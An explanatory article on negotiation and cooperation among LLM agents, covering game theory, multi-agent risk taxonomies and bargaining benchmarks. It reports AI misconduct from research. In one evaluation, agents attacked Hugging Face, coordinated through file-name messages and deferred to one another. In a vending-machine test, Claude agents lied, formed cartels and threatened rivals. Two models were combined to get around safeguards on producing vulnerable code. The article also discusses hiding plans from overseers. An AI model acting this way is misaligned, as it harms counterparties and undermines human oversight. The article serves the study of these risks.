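# Negotiation and Cooperation among AI Agents Built on Language Models, and the Safety Risks

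## Agents, principals and the games they play

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large amount of text to produce more text, including working computer code. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. An LLM agent is an LLM connected to tools or actions and set to pursue a goal over many steps. Companies and individuals use these agents to buy, book, schedule and write software, and the more they do so, the more often agents have to deal with one another. Researchers who work on negotiation and cooperation among agents study the results of those dealings and whether they leave people better or worse off.

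A language model by itself only turns text into text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a "harness", ordinary code that calls the model repeatedly. Suppose a restaurant owner asks an agent to buy 40 kilos of tomatoes by Friday for at most €100. The harness gives the model a text containing this instruction and a list of available tools. The model outputs a request to send a particular message to a wholesaler. The harness sends the message, adds the wholesaler's reply to the text, and calls the model again. This repeats until the model outputs an order or a statement that no deal is possible. Nobody has to approve the steps in between, and the wholesaler's replies may well come from another LLM agent.

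The restaurant owner is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Much of AI safety concerns the relation between agent and principal, especially whether the agent does what its principal wants. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call this a "vertical" problem, because the principal's wishes take priority over the machine's. "Horizontal" problems arise between two or more principals whose wishes should all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal one. Even if the restaurant owner's agent and the wholesaler's agent both serve their principals faithfully, they can still wreck a deal that both principals wanted.

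Agents meet in roughly three ways, and the restaurant's agent could encounter all three. It may work with an agent that has the same principal, such as one that keeps the restaurant's books. Because they share a principal, trouble between them should come only from misunderstanding or bad timing. It may also meet the wholesaler's agent, whose principal wants a higher price. Or it may share a resource with strangers, such as the agents of twenty other restaurants all trying to book the last delivery slot on Friday. These agents may never exchange a message, and the only sign of the others may be that the slot is taken.

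### Coordination, cooperation and negotiation

Coordination means fitting actions together so that they do not clash, whether or not interests differ. Drivers coordinate when they all keep to the same side of the road, and hardly any of them care which side it is. Two drivers racing for the same parking space also coordinate in this way, although their interests conflict.

Cooperation means acting so that a group does better than it would if each member pursued only its own gain. Housemates who take turns cleaning the kitchen are cooperating. Each would have an easier week by leaving the job to the others, but if they all did that, the kitchen would become unusable.

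Negotiation is the exchange of offers and arguments to reach an agreement when interests partly conflict, as when two people haggle over a used bicycle. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Faratin and colleagues (2001) describe it as a search through possible deals. Each party starts with a set of deals it would accept, and agreement is possible only where these sets overlap. A negotiator must at least be able to make proposals and respond to them. A response such as "the price is fine but Friday is too late" is more useful than a bare "no" because it tells the other side which part of the offer to change. They argue that software agents need to negotiate because an autonomous agent controls its own behaviour, so other agents cannot give it orders and must win its consent.

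The meaning of "cooperation" varies between fields. Jennings and colleagues use the word only for work towards a common objective, whereas Dafoe and colleagues apply it to any joint improvement in welfare. The wider sense suits agents with different owners better, since a restaurant and a wholesaler have no common objective but can both profit from a sale.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff table, which lists one player's options in the rows and the other's in the columns. Each cell gives both players' payoffs for that pair of choices.

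The best-known payoff table is the prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about a prosecutor who tempts each of two suspects to confess against the other, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) also has a version that is easier to put numbers on. Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red ones, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue ones. Without knowing what the other will do, each must decide whether to give their cap away. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 2. If they swap, each has 2. If both keep their caps, each has 1. If Rose gives and Bill keeps, Bill has both caps, worth 3 in total, and Rose has nothing.

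| Bill's payoff, Rose's payoff | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 2 by giving and 3 by keeping. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 0 by giving and 1 by keeping. Keeping is better by 1 in both cases, so Bill does not need to guess what Rose will do. Game theorists say that defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a player more whatever the other player does. The same reasoning holds for Rose, so both keep their caps and get 1 each, although a swap would have given each of them 2.

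Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these payoffs in *CoopEval*, a set of tests of cooperation among LLM agents. They point out that the result arises because cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. A social dilemma is any situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest example, and the unwashed kitchen has the same structure with more players.

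Many decent people do swap caps, but the argument assumes that the numbers in the table already include everything a player cares about. If Bill also took some pleasure in Rose's gains, the table would need different numbers. Giving lowers his payoff by 1 and raises hers by 2, so he does better by giving if each unit she gains is worth more than half a unit to him. For an LLM agent, the payoffs therefore depend on its instructions. An agent told to get as much as possible for its principal faces the table as it stands, while one told to look after both sides may not be in a dilemma at all.

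A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. We can find the equilibria in the table by checking whether either player would gain by switching from each cell. At 2, 2 Bill could switch to keeping and get 3, so that cell is not an equilibrium. At 3, 0 Rose could switch and get 1 instead of 0, and at 0, 3 Bill could do the same. At 1, 1 a player who switches alone drops to 0, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

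A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Going from payoffs of 1, 1 to 2, 2 is a Pareto improvement. Going from 1, 1 to 3, 0 is not, even though the total rises from 2 to 3, because Rose's payoff falls from 1 to 0. An equilibrium can be stable and still be bad for everyone in it, and most schemes for making agents cooperate are meant to make good outcomes stable.

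### The stag hunt

Cooperation can also fail when nobody has anything to gain by cheating. The usual illustration comes from Rousseau, who imagined hunters lying in wait for a stag while a hare runs past one of them. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, assigns payoffs to a version with two hunters. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. If both go after the stag, they get 4 each, but a hunter who goes after it alone gets nothing.

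| First hunter's payoff, second hunter's payoff | Second hunts stag | Second hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **First hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First hunts hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other hunter is after the stag, a hunter has no temptation to leave, since joining in gives 4 and hunting hare gives 3. If the other is after hare, the best reply is hare, since 3 beats 0. The game thus has two Nash equilibria, and the one with the stag is a Pareto improvement on the one with the hares. Two sensible hunters who end up at 3, 3 do so because each doubts that the other will go after the stag.

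The table also shows how much the hunters must trust each other to hunt stag. If the chance that the other hunter goes for the stag is *p*, hunting stag brings 4*p* on average, while hunting hare always brings 3. The stag is therefore the better choice only when *p* is above three quarters. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so sets *p* at one half, expects 2 from the stag and takes the hare.

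Hunting the stag is riskier in larger groups. Suppose the hunt needs everybody, and a hunter is 90% sure of each companion independently. With two companions, the chance that both cooperate is 81%, which is high enough to make the stag the better bet. With three, the chance falls to 73% and the hare becomes the better bet, even though the hunter trusts each companion as much as before. Skyrms notes that David Hume had the same worry. Hume thought that two neighbours could easily agree to drain a meadow but that a thousand never would.

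Communication helps more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues note that in a stag hunt a plain announcement can be enough. If one hunter says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is to hunt stag, and the speaker then does best by hunting stag too. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible, because the speaker does better by defecting whether or not the listener believes it. Cooperation requires a change to the game, such as repeated meetings or a binding contract. Even repetition may be only a partial solution. Skyrms shows that it can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which players no longer gain by defecting against a cooperator but still have to trust each other to cooperate.

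LLM agents can easily message each other, so it matters a good deal which game they are playing. Two agents that both hunt hare in a stag hunt have miscoordinated, two that defect on each other in a prisoner's dilemma are in conflict, and agents that cooperate at the expense of outsiders are colluding.

### Where the research comes from

In early 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row. The experiments that made the game famous came three decades later, when the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs that would play it repeatedly against one another. The first tournament drew 14 entries and the second 63. Tit for tat, a very simple program that cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. Many readers took this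 as general advice on how to get along with others, which was probably too much to conclude from two tournaments. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, rescored the first tournament as a contest with preliminary groups and a final. Across every possible division into groups, tit for tat won only 11% of the time. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the second tournament's surviving code running again and played it 25,000 times. Tit for tat came first in about 63% of the runs, but the original field of opponents turned out to suit it especially well. During the 1990s, computer scientists working on multi-agent systems, meaning groups of interacting programs, turned to auctions, trading and automated negotiation. They put much of their effort into protocols, the rules that fix who may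 send which message and when.

By 2020 the most celebrated results in machine learning with several players came from chess, Go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Dafoe and colleagues argued that such games are a poor guide to the world. Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only how each player ranks the outcomes, and in the great majority of these the players have some interest in common. Dafoe's group proposed a research programme, Cooperative AI, on what agents need to find those common gains: understanding of one another, communication, credible commitments and institutions. Language models then made it possible to test one agent in dozens of games, because an LLM agent can read the rules of any game described in words. Tewolde and colleagues point out that programmers had to build earlier agents for one set of rules, so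 it was hard to say what "the same" agent would be under different rules. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, warn that newcomers risk solving again what earlier research on agents had already solved, and that ordinary language brings back ambiguities that formal message languages were meant to keep out. The new agents are also much harder to inspect. Tit for tat's whole strategy fits in one line of Axelrod's surviving Fortran code, which sets the next move equal to the opponent's last one. An LLM agent's strategy is encoded in billions of numerical weights, and researchers mostly learn what it is by watching the agent play.

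## Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

Most AI safety tests examine one system at a time. An evaluator checks whether the system does what its principal wants and whether it causes harm. An agent can pass such a test and still, when it interacts with other agents, contribute to a result that nobody wanted.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) mentions an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Suppose the town has 10 restaurants with 20 tables each. An evaluator who tests one assistant sees ten bookings, nine cancellations and a satisfied user, and 190 tables stay free for everyone else in the meantime. If 20 people use the same assistant, they hold all 200 tables, and the next household cannot book anywhere until 180 tables are released, perhaps an hour before dinner. Every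 assistant did what its user wanted. An evaluator testing one assistant might still object to the nine spare bookings, but only by considering what happens when everybody makes them.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar point mathematically. In its definitions, a group is unsafe if any member ever calls a program from a list of dangerous ones, and an agent is safe in isolation if it never does so when running alone, whatever its input. Agents in a group can send each other numbers. The paper constructs two numbered families of agents. Every agent is safe in isolation, but a pair with one agent from each family is unsafe exactly when their numbers match. This rules out any general guarantee that safe agents make a safe group. Testing each agent alone would correctly find it safe but miss the danger in the matching pairs, and testing it with a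 handful of partners would probably miss it too. The construction is artificial, so it doesn't show how often real agents combine badly.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort group failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate in the first place.

| | People want cooperation | People want competition |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents share a goal** | Miscoordination | Collusion |
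| **Goals partly conflict** | Conflict | Collusion |

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to act together. Agents share a goal only if they win or lose as a team, so two agents that each want the same prize don't qualify. For example, when one model had learned the American rule of pulling over to the right for an ambulance and another had learned the Indian rule of pulling over to the left, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations.

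Conflict is a failure to cooperate because the agents' goals differ. Hammond and colleagues use the word for any outcome where a Pareto improvement was possible, so it covers an overfished lake as well as a war. It does not apply when the agents' goals are completely opposed, because then no joint gain is possible.

Collusion is cooperation among agents that is unwanted because it harms others. For instance, after German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. People may disagree about whether cooperation is wanted. The owners of two stations in a price war see it as a conflict, but drivers would like it to continue.

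More capable agents should miscoordinate less, because they communicate and predict each other better. Hammond's group does not expect greater capability to reduce conflict and collusion. In those cases the agents' own goals differ from what people want, and pursuing them more skillfully may make things worse.

### Seven risk factors

The same report lists seven conditions that make these failures more likely. They overlap, and a single incident can involve several.

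Information asymmetry means that some agents know things that others do not. The owner of a good used car will tell a buyer that it is good, but so will the owner of a bad one. The buyer cannot rely on either, so a sale that would suit both sides may never happen. Promises about the future create problems of commitment and trust in much the same way. On one account of the First World War, Germany feared Russia's growing power, and Russia could not credibly promise not to use it.

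Network effects come from the way agents are connected. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and checked how many factual questions it could still answer from the text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. The average drop was about five percentage points per rewrite, which an editor checking a single step might well let through.

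Destabilising dynamics arise when agents keep reacting to one another. In 2011 two simple pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a biology textbook to $24 million. Suppose one program always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first. Each round then multiplies the price by about 1.24 (1.25 × 0.99), so a $100 book passes $1 million after 44 rounds. A larger case came in May 2010, when the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that trading algorithms contributed to the crash but did not cause it.

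Selection pressures from training and users' choices determine which kinds of agent survive. When Vallinder and Hughes let successful strategies pass from one generation of agents to the next, cooperation declined among GPT-4 agents but stayed high among Claude agents.

Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has. For example, a termite colony builds a mound that no single termite could. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) describes the worry that simple AI systems could accidentally form such a "super-agent". In 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case among LLM agents that posed an obvious risk. A possible case has since appeared. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), describes how OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, left each other messages in file names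 and called themselves a "swarm". One agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so. But an agent would probably have found the messages only if it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may mostly have amplified existing bad behaviour.

Multi-agent security covers attacks that require several agents. Jones and colleagues split the task of producing vulnerable code between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker one without them. Together the models succeeded in 43% of attempts, while neither succeeded in more than 3% alone.

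A taxonomy like this helps researchers decide where to look, but Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Microphysics* that it cannot show which rules of interaction are enough to produce a given failure, or how many agents it takes.

### The argument for a separate problem

Lewis Hammond set out the report's reasoning in a talk, also called *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Advanced agents will soon deal with one another, sometimes where the stakes are high. Such settings bring risks of a different kind from those of a single agent, and too little research addresses them. Most of the dispute is about whether the risks really differ in kind. The case that they do can be put like this:

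1. What happens to people depends on the combination of several agents' actions, including their order.
2. Each agent controls only its own actions and sees only some of the others'.
3. Developers mostly test agents one at a time.
4. Good results in those tests therefore do not show that a group of agents will behave well.

The restaurant bookings illustrate the first two premises, and studies of LLM agents at work provide some evidence for them. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, 2026) found this pattern across 12 business and software tasks, partly because agents working on a narrow piece of a job dropped the ethical limits that applied to the whole job. *Position* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents with fixed roles took their turns caused large swings in results. The premise about testing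 has also held up fairly well. By August 2026, Anderson could find only one competitive multi-agent test in developers' published model reports, along with some basic team tests for Claude Opus 5.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) accepts that safe agents can make an unsafe group, but notes that none of the studies it discusses established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Some apparent group failures may be ordinary flaws in single agents that appear only when they interact with others. Susceptibility to peer pressure seems to be one such flaw. According to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), agents that gave acceptable answers alone could switch to the opposite view under pressure from a majority, and invented peers could sway them as well as real ones. A tester could therefore look for this weakness using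 one agent and invented peers. Anderson replies that tests on one agent cannot show how a large group would develop or what it could do. This argument is convincing for price spirals and mass bookings, but less so for peer pressure.

*Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety* argues that cooperation could fail catastrophically even among aligned agents, but warns that toy games with current models are not robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in the real world.

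### Agents aligned with everyone

The report by Hammond and colleagues calls an agent aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal. Other writers also require an aligned agent to do what is good. A critic could say that the whole problem of safe agents making an unsafe group comes from using the less demanding definition.

The prisoner's dilemma supports the critic, because it disappears if Bill's agent and Rose's agent both aim for the highest total payoff. Each cap is worth more to the other player, so both agents give their caps away.

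The same change does not solve the stag hunt. Two hunters get 8 in total if both hunt stag, 6 if both hunt hare, and 3 if they split. If one agent expects the other to hunt hare, hunting hare is still best for the pair. If the other hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag yields an average total of 3 + 5*p* and hunting hare yields 6 − 3*p*, so stag is better only when *p* is above three eighths. The threshold for selfish hunters was three quarters, so caring about everyone halves how likely the other must be to hunt stag, but each agent still needs some confidence in the other. Agents with the same goal can still have different information, and they may lack the time to share it or have to keep some of it private.

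People may not want to use impartial agents. A restaurant owner is unlikely to keep paying for one that values the wholesaler's profit as highly as the restaurant's. If Rose sends an impartial agent and Bill a selfish one, Rose ends up with nothing and Bill with both caps. Choosing an agent is then a prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs. Bill and Rose could promise each other to use impartial agents, but each would gain by breaking the promise, and neither can easily check what the other's agent is set to do. People also disagree about what counts as serving everyone, and researchers have not settled how an agent should weigh the wishes of several principals.

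Another response is to align the group as a whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found that a designated safety lead and a shared document of safety rules brought teams of Claude models back to the standard of single agents. This is encouraging for a company that runs the whole team, but rival companies would first have to agree on the same lead and rules. Hammond and colleagues also concede that cooperative agents can do little if their principals are bent on hurting each other, though they think such cases are fairly rare.

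### When cooperative skills do harm

The skills that help agents cooperate can also help them threaten, deceive and exclude. An agent that predicts its counterpart well may find a deal that suits both sides or a weakness to exploit. A team that shares plans over a private channel can use it to hide those plans from an overseer. Easy communication among agents can also push people out. In one online forum, bots that were supposed to improve the discussion talked mostly to each other and sidelined the human members.

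The ability to make binding commitments can help people cooperate, but it can also cause harm. Two companies that can bind themselves to a contract can trade without trusting each other. A ransomware gang that can bind itself to restore a victim's files after payment will collect more ransoms. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. The threat was credible because people would have had little chance to stop the system once something triggered it, which also meant that a false alarm would have been catastrophic.

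Hammond and colleagues doubt that anyone can fully separate the good uses from the bad, so they look for measures that help cooperation more than coercion. They suggest restricting automated commitments where mistakes would be disastrous, and designing agents that can renegotiate when circumstances change. They also favour giving agents permanent identifiers so that agents can build reputations. An agent could earn a reputation for carrying out threats too, but it would have to accept the losses from carrying them out and then escape punishment.

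Keeping a human in charge is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. In 2003 the operators of an automated US missile defence system had one minute to override it, but they trusted it and let it shoot down a British plane, killing both people on board. A human veto also makes a commitment less credible, since other parties know that someone may step in.

### How far training prepares current models

Developers do not currently train LLM agents to handle strategic interactions with competing or hostile agents, according to the consensus document of a May 2026 scientific meeting on AI safety in Singapore. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on the document. Research on other kinds of learning agents has shown that training can make cooperation more reliable, but according to the document, developers have not yet applied these methods to the leading language models.

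Anderson's account from three months later suggests that this needs some qualification. Developers do train models as subagents, which carry out parts of a job under another agent's direction. OpenAI believes this training was an important reason its agents deferred to one another in the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic has also trained Claude to withstand hostile agents, and the results show that training a model to resist exploitation can lead it to exploit others. In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which agents run competing vending-machine businesses, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels, threaten rivals and refuse refunds. Anthropic blamed the combination of this training and training on business tasks, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out for Claude Opus 4.8.

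## How two agents bargain over a price

Two LLM agents that haggle over a price start with different instructions, and neither sees the other's. The seller's agent receives a description of the goods, the lowest price its principal will take and an instruction to earn as much as possible. The buyer's agent receives the highest price its principal will pay and an instruction to pay as little as possible. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a set of negotiation tests, the buyer's agent also gets the permitted range of prices, the number of rounds left and a record of the talks so far. It has to use the seller's offers, timing and wording to guess how low the seller would go and how urgently the seller needs a sale.

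In many experiments, the model writes a private thought on each turn, then a message to the other side, then a formal action such as an offer of $30, an acceptance or a decision to quit. The software running the experiment passes on only the message and the action. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a negotiation by a buyer's agent that had been trained with rewards for good deals. The seller's cost was $23.24 and the buyer's budget was $56. The seller rejected $25 and asked for $35. The buyer's agent noted privately that $35 was within budget, but it offered $30 and told the seller it could go no higher. They settled at $30.

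### Reservation prices and surplus

A reservation price is the worst price a party would accept, so it is a minimum for the seller and a maximum for the buyer. The prices between the two form the bargaining range. In the negotiation above, the range ran from $23.24 to $56. The difference, $32.76, is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal, and the agreed price determines how the parties split it. At $30, the buyer gained $26 and the seller $6.76, so the bluff helped the buyer get about four fifths of the surplus.

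Sometimes no price is acceptable to both agents. One buyer in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) has a hidden budget of $17.64 and faces a seller whose cost is $18.75, so the talks should end without a deal. A high rate of agreement is therefore not by itself a sign of skill, since an agent that agrees too readily will also accept bad deals. In an example from Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, an agent paid $900 for an iPhone on behalf of a buyer who had hoped to spend $500.

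### What the price should be

Suppose a desk cost its seller 40 and is worth 100 to a buyer, so the surplus from a sale is 60. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*. Both are better off with any price between 40 and 100 than with no deal, but this range does not determine which price they will agree on.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out four conditions that a reasonable division should meet. It should leave no joint gain unused, treat the parties alike if their positions are alike, not depend on the units each party uses to measure its gains, and not change when options the parties would not have chosen become unavailable. The only rule that meets all four is to choose the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. Prices of 60 and 80 both give a product of 800 (20 × 40 and 40 × 20), while a price of 70 gives 30 × 30 = 900, the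 largest possible product. The Nash bargaining solution therefore splits the surplus evenly.

Nash's rule gives a price but doesn't describe how two people would arrive at it. The economist Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure in 1982. The seller names a price, and the buyer accepts or rejects it. After a rejection the buyer names a price, and they take turns until one accepts, with no limit on the number of rounds. Both parties lose by waiting, because each values a gain in the next round at only *d* times the same gain now. If *d* is 0.9, a gain of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

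Let *x* be the share of the surplus that goes to whoever makes the current offer. If the buyer rejects the seller's price, she makes the next offer and gets *x* one round later, which is worth *dx* to her now. The seller must therefore offer her *dx* and has no reason to offer more, so the seller keeps 1 − *dx*. Because the seller is making the current offer, this share is also *x*, so *x* = 1 − *dx* and *x* = 1/(1 + *d*).

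At *d* = 0.9 the seller's share is 1/1.9, or about 53%. That gives him 31.6 of the 60, so the price is 71.6. The buyer gets 28.4 and accepts at once, because if she rejected the offer she could expect 31.6 in the next round, which is worth 28.4 now (31.6 times 0.9). If she had made the first offer, the price would have been 68.4. The advantage of going first shrinks as less value is lost to delay, and as *d* approaches 1 the price approaches Nash's 70.

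The result changes greatly when one party is less patient than the other. If the seller makes the first offer, the same reasoning gives the seller a share of (1 − *b*)/(1 − *sb*), where *s* is the seller's discount factor and *b* is the buyer's.

| Seller's discount factor | Buyer's discount factor | Seller's gain | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 48.6 | 88.6 |
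| 0.9 | 0.4 | 56.3 | 96.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 49.4 |

The more patient party has more bargaining power because it loses less by rejecting an offer and waiting for the next one. A buyer with a discount factor of 0.4 gains from rejecting an offer only if the next one is more than 2.5 times as good for her. The seller knows this, and so offers her very little.

A good alternative can also give a party power, but the two theories treat it differently. Suppose the buyer could get the same desk elsewhere for 90. She would then gain 10 without a deal with this seller, and if we count only her gain beyond that, Nash's price falls from 70 to 65. In Rubinstein's game the price stays at 71.6, because the buyer already gains 28.4 from the deal and a threat to leave for a gain of 10 isn't credible.

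Both theories assume that each party knows the other's limit. If the seller doesn't know the buyer's limit, good deals can fail even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the buyer's value is either 100 or 50 with equal probability, and the seller can make only one offer. Asking 50 earns the seller 10 for certain. Asking just under 100 earns almost 60 half the time, or nearly 30 on average, so the seller does better asking the high price. Half the time, the buyer's value is 50 and the desk goes unsold. With more rounds, a buyer can reject the high price to show that her value is low, but a buyer who values the desk at 100 has a reason to do the same, so sensible bargaining involves some delay.

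### Patience as an instruction

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) measures how close LLM agents come to such a standard. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer and a seller had to agree on a quantity of goods and a total payment. Each unit cost the seller 30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for 60. Only the buyer knew whether to expect high demand, around 80 units, or low demand, around 40. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds and attached a message to each offer. Their instructions contained the payoff formulas and both parties' discount factors, but not the best strategy, which Liang and Xu worked out separately as a benchmark.

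In the main experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself (self-play). The agents reached a deal in 98.9% of 2,160 negotiations and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, but they took 2.98 rounds on average, while the benchmark needs 1.25. After discounting for the delay, they kept 66% of the surplus, compared with 96% in the benchmark. Much of this loss would not occur in practice, because two LLM agents can exchange offers in seconds, but it would if, say, a manager had to approve every offer.

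The sellers' opening offers were one cause of the delay. In the benchmark, a seller's first offer suits a buyer with high demand, who accepts it, while a buyer with low demand rejects it and proposes a smaller order. The LLM sellers instead opened with about 60 units on average, which was halfway between the two levels of demand and suited neither type of buyer. The buyers' bluffing was closer to what theory predicts. Buyers with high demand pretended to have low demand in about 14% of their turns, and buyers with low demand almost never pretended to have high demand.

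Patience shifted the division of the surplus in the predicted direction, but by much less than predicted. With a patient seller (0.9) and an impatient buyer (0.4), the benchmark gives the buyer about 13% of the surplus, but the LLM buyers got 40%. With the two factors reversed, the benchmark gives the buyer 91%, but they got 71%. For the desk, the benchmark prices would be about 92 and 45, and the LLM agents' prices would be about 76 and 57. All nine models reached splits closer to even than the benchmark. Liang and Xu do not identify the cause, but note that GPT-5.2's private reasoning often mentioned fair splits.

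Patience accounts for about 14% of the variation in the buyer's share of the surplus. The paper calls it the strongest single driver because it accounts for 90% of the variation that the analysis explains, but the analysis explains only 15% of the total. The analysis also leaves out which company made the model, even though that mattered a lot.

Making the first offer hardly mattered, even though the agents' instructions stated that the proposer gets the larger share. Buyers got 54.1% of the surplus when they went first and 52.8% when they did not. Rubinstein's formula predicts a gap of 5 to 9 percentage points for the discount factors in the study.

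A human trader's patience depends mostly on their circumstances, but an LLM agent's patience is a number in its instructions, which the principal can set higher or lower than their own losses from waiting would justify. Under Rubinstein's formula, a party that appears more patient gets more, which suggests that principals should exaggerate. Liang and Xu tested this by changing one agent's stated discount factor while holding the other's at 0.9, then valuing the results at the principal's true factor. When the true factor was 0.7, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their instructions gave 0.9 instead. When the true factor was 0.9, stating it truthfully was best for all nine.

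Buyers were less predictable. With a true factor of 0.9, five of the nine models did better when their instructions understated their patience. GPT-5-mini gained 234 units of profit from a stated factor of 0.7, a large gain given that sellers' average profits were in the hundreds. This is probably because less patient agents stop haggling sooner. Negotiations took 3.4 rounds when both factors were 0.9 and 2.6 when the buyer's was 0.4.

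These results depend on each agent receiving the other's stated patience as a fact, which is unusual. A real seller has no reason to believe a buyer who claims to be in no hurry. If every principal can write any number into the instructions, the other side learns very little from a stated number. Liang and Xu leave hidden patience and exaggeration by both sides to later work.

### The same model against different partners

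In self-play, the buyer got 40% of the surplus on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The order stayed the same when Liang and Xu removed discounting from the instructions. The pattern also held when they allowed only numbers and no messages, so persuasive language cannot fully explain the differences. Language did matter for some models, such as GPT-5-mini, whose buyers got 42% with messages and 51% without.

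Self-play results did not reliably predict results in cross-play, in which an agent meets a different model. Gemini 3 Pro split the surplus almost evenly with itself. Against the leading OpenAI and Alibaba models, it took 67% as a buyer and 48% as a seller, the best result of the three in both roles. It usually opened by claiming 82–92% of the surplus. A copy of itself made the same demand, so the two cancelled out, but the other models conceded. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% as a seller in cross-play. Its buyers took 91% of the surplus in self-play, but this was due in good part to its weak selling and not only to skill at buying.

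Among OpenAI's models, the stronger one got the better deal. GPT-5.2 gave up 35% of the surplus when selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini gave up 52% when selling to GPT-5.2. Anthropic found a similar advantage for stronger agents in Project Deal, a market in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings.

Weak models also accepted losses, though every agent's instructions forbade it. One party lost money in 19% of deals between the weakest models from each company, 0.6% of those in the middle group, and none of those between the strongest. Nearly all the bad deals came from GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the only two models in the study that do not reason at length before answering. In about four fifths of the bad deals, the buyer had overestimated its revenue. Liang and Xu recommend that ordinary code check both sides' profit before a deal becomes final.

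### People and programs in the same game

A benchmark shows what ideal bargainers would do, but people may bargain differently. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares people, LLM agents and a specialised program in the same trading game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone. Each player privately draws a value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other colour. If blue chips are worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both can gain by trading blue for green. Players take turns proposing a total of nine swaps and see which ones the others accept. The 216 human participants received their gains in real money.

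The researchers then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent lists every value the other players might hold and assigns each a probability. After each acceptance or refusal, it removes the values that are inconsistent with that response. It then proposes the swap with the highest expected gain for itself, based on both the size of the gain and the chance that someone will accept.

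The Bayesian agents captured 74–80% of the largest possible surplus. In the version with three colours, GPT-4o captured 62% and people 59%, while Gemini stayed between 42% and 45% across the versions. GPT-4o and people earned similar surpluses but made different offers. People mostly proposed to swap equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered more chips than it asked for, sometimes as many as five for one, and a fair number of its proposals would have left it worse off. Other copies of GPT-4o accepted most of them. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they offered and were often refused, but still earned the most.

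GPT-4o also agreed to trades too early. In one of the study's examples, a player gained $1.80 by swapping nine red chips for nine blue ones. On the next turn, someone offered ten blue chips for ten red, which would have been worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left. The researchers found many such cases, in which LLM agents committed their chips early and could not take better offers later.

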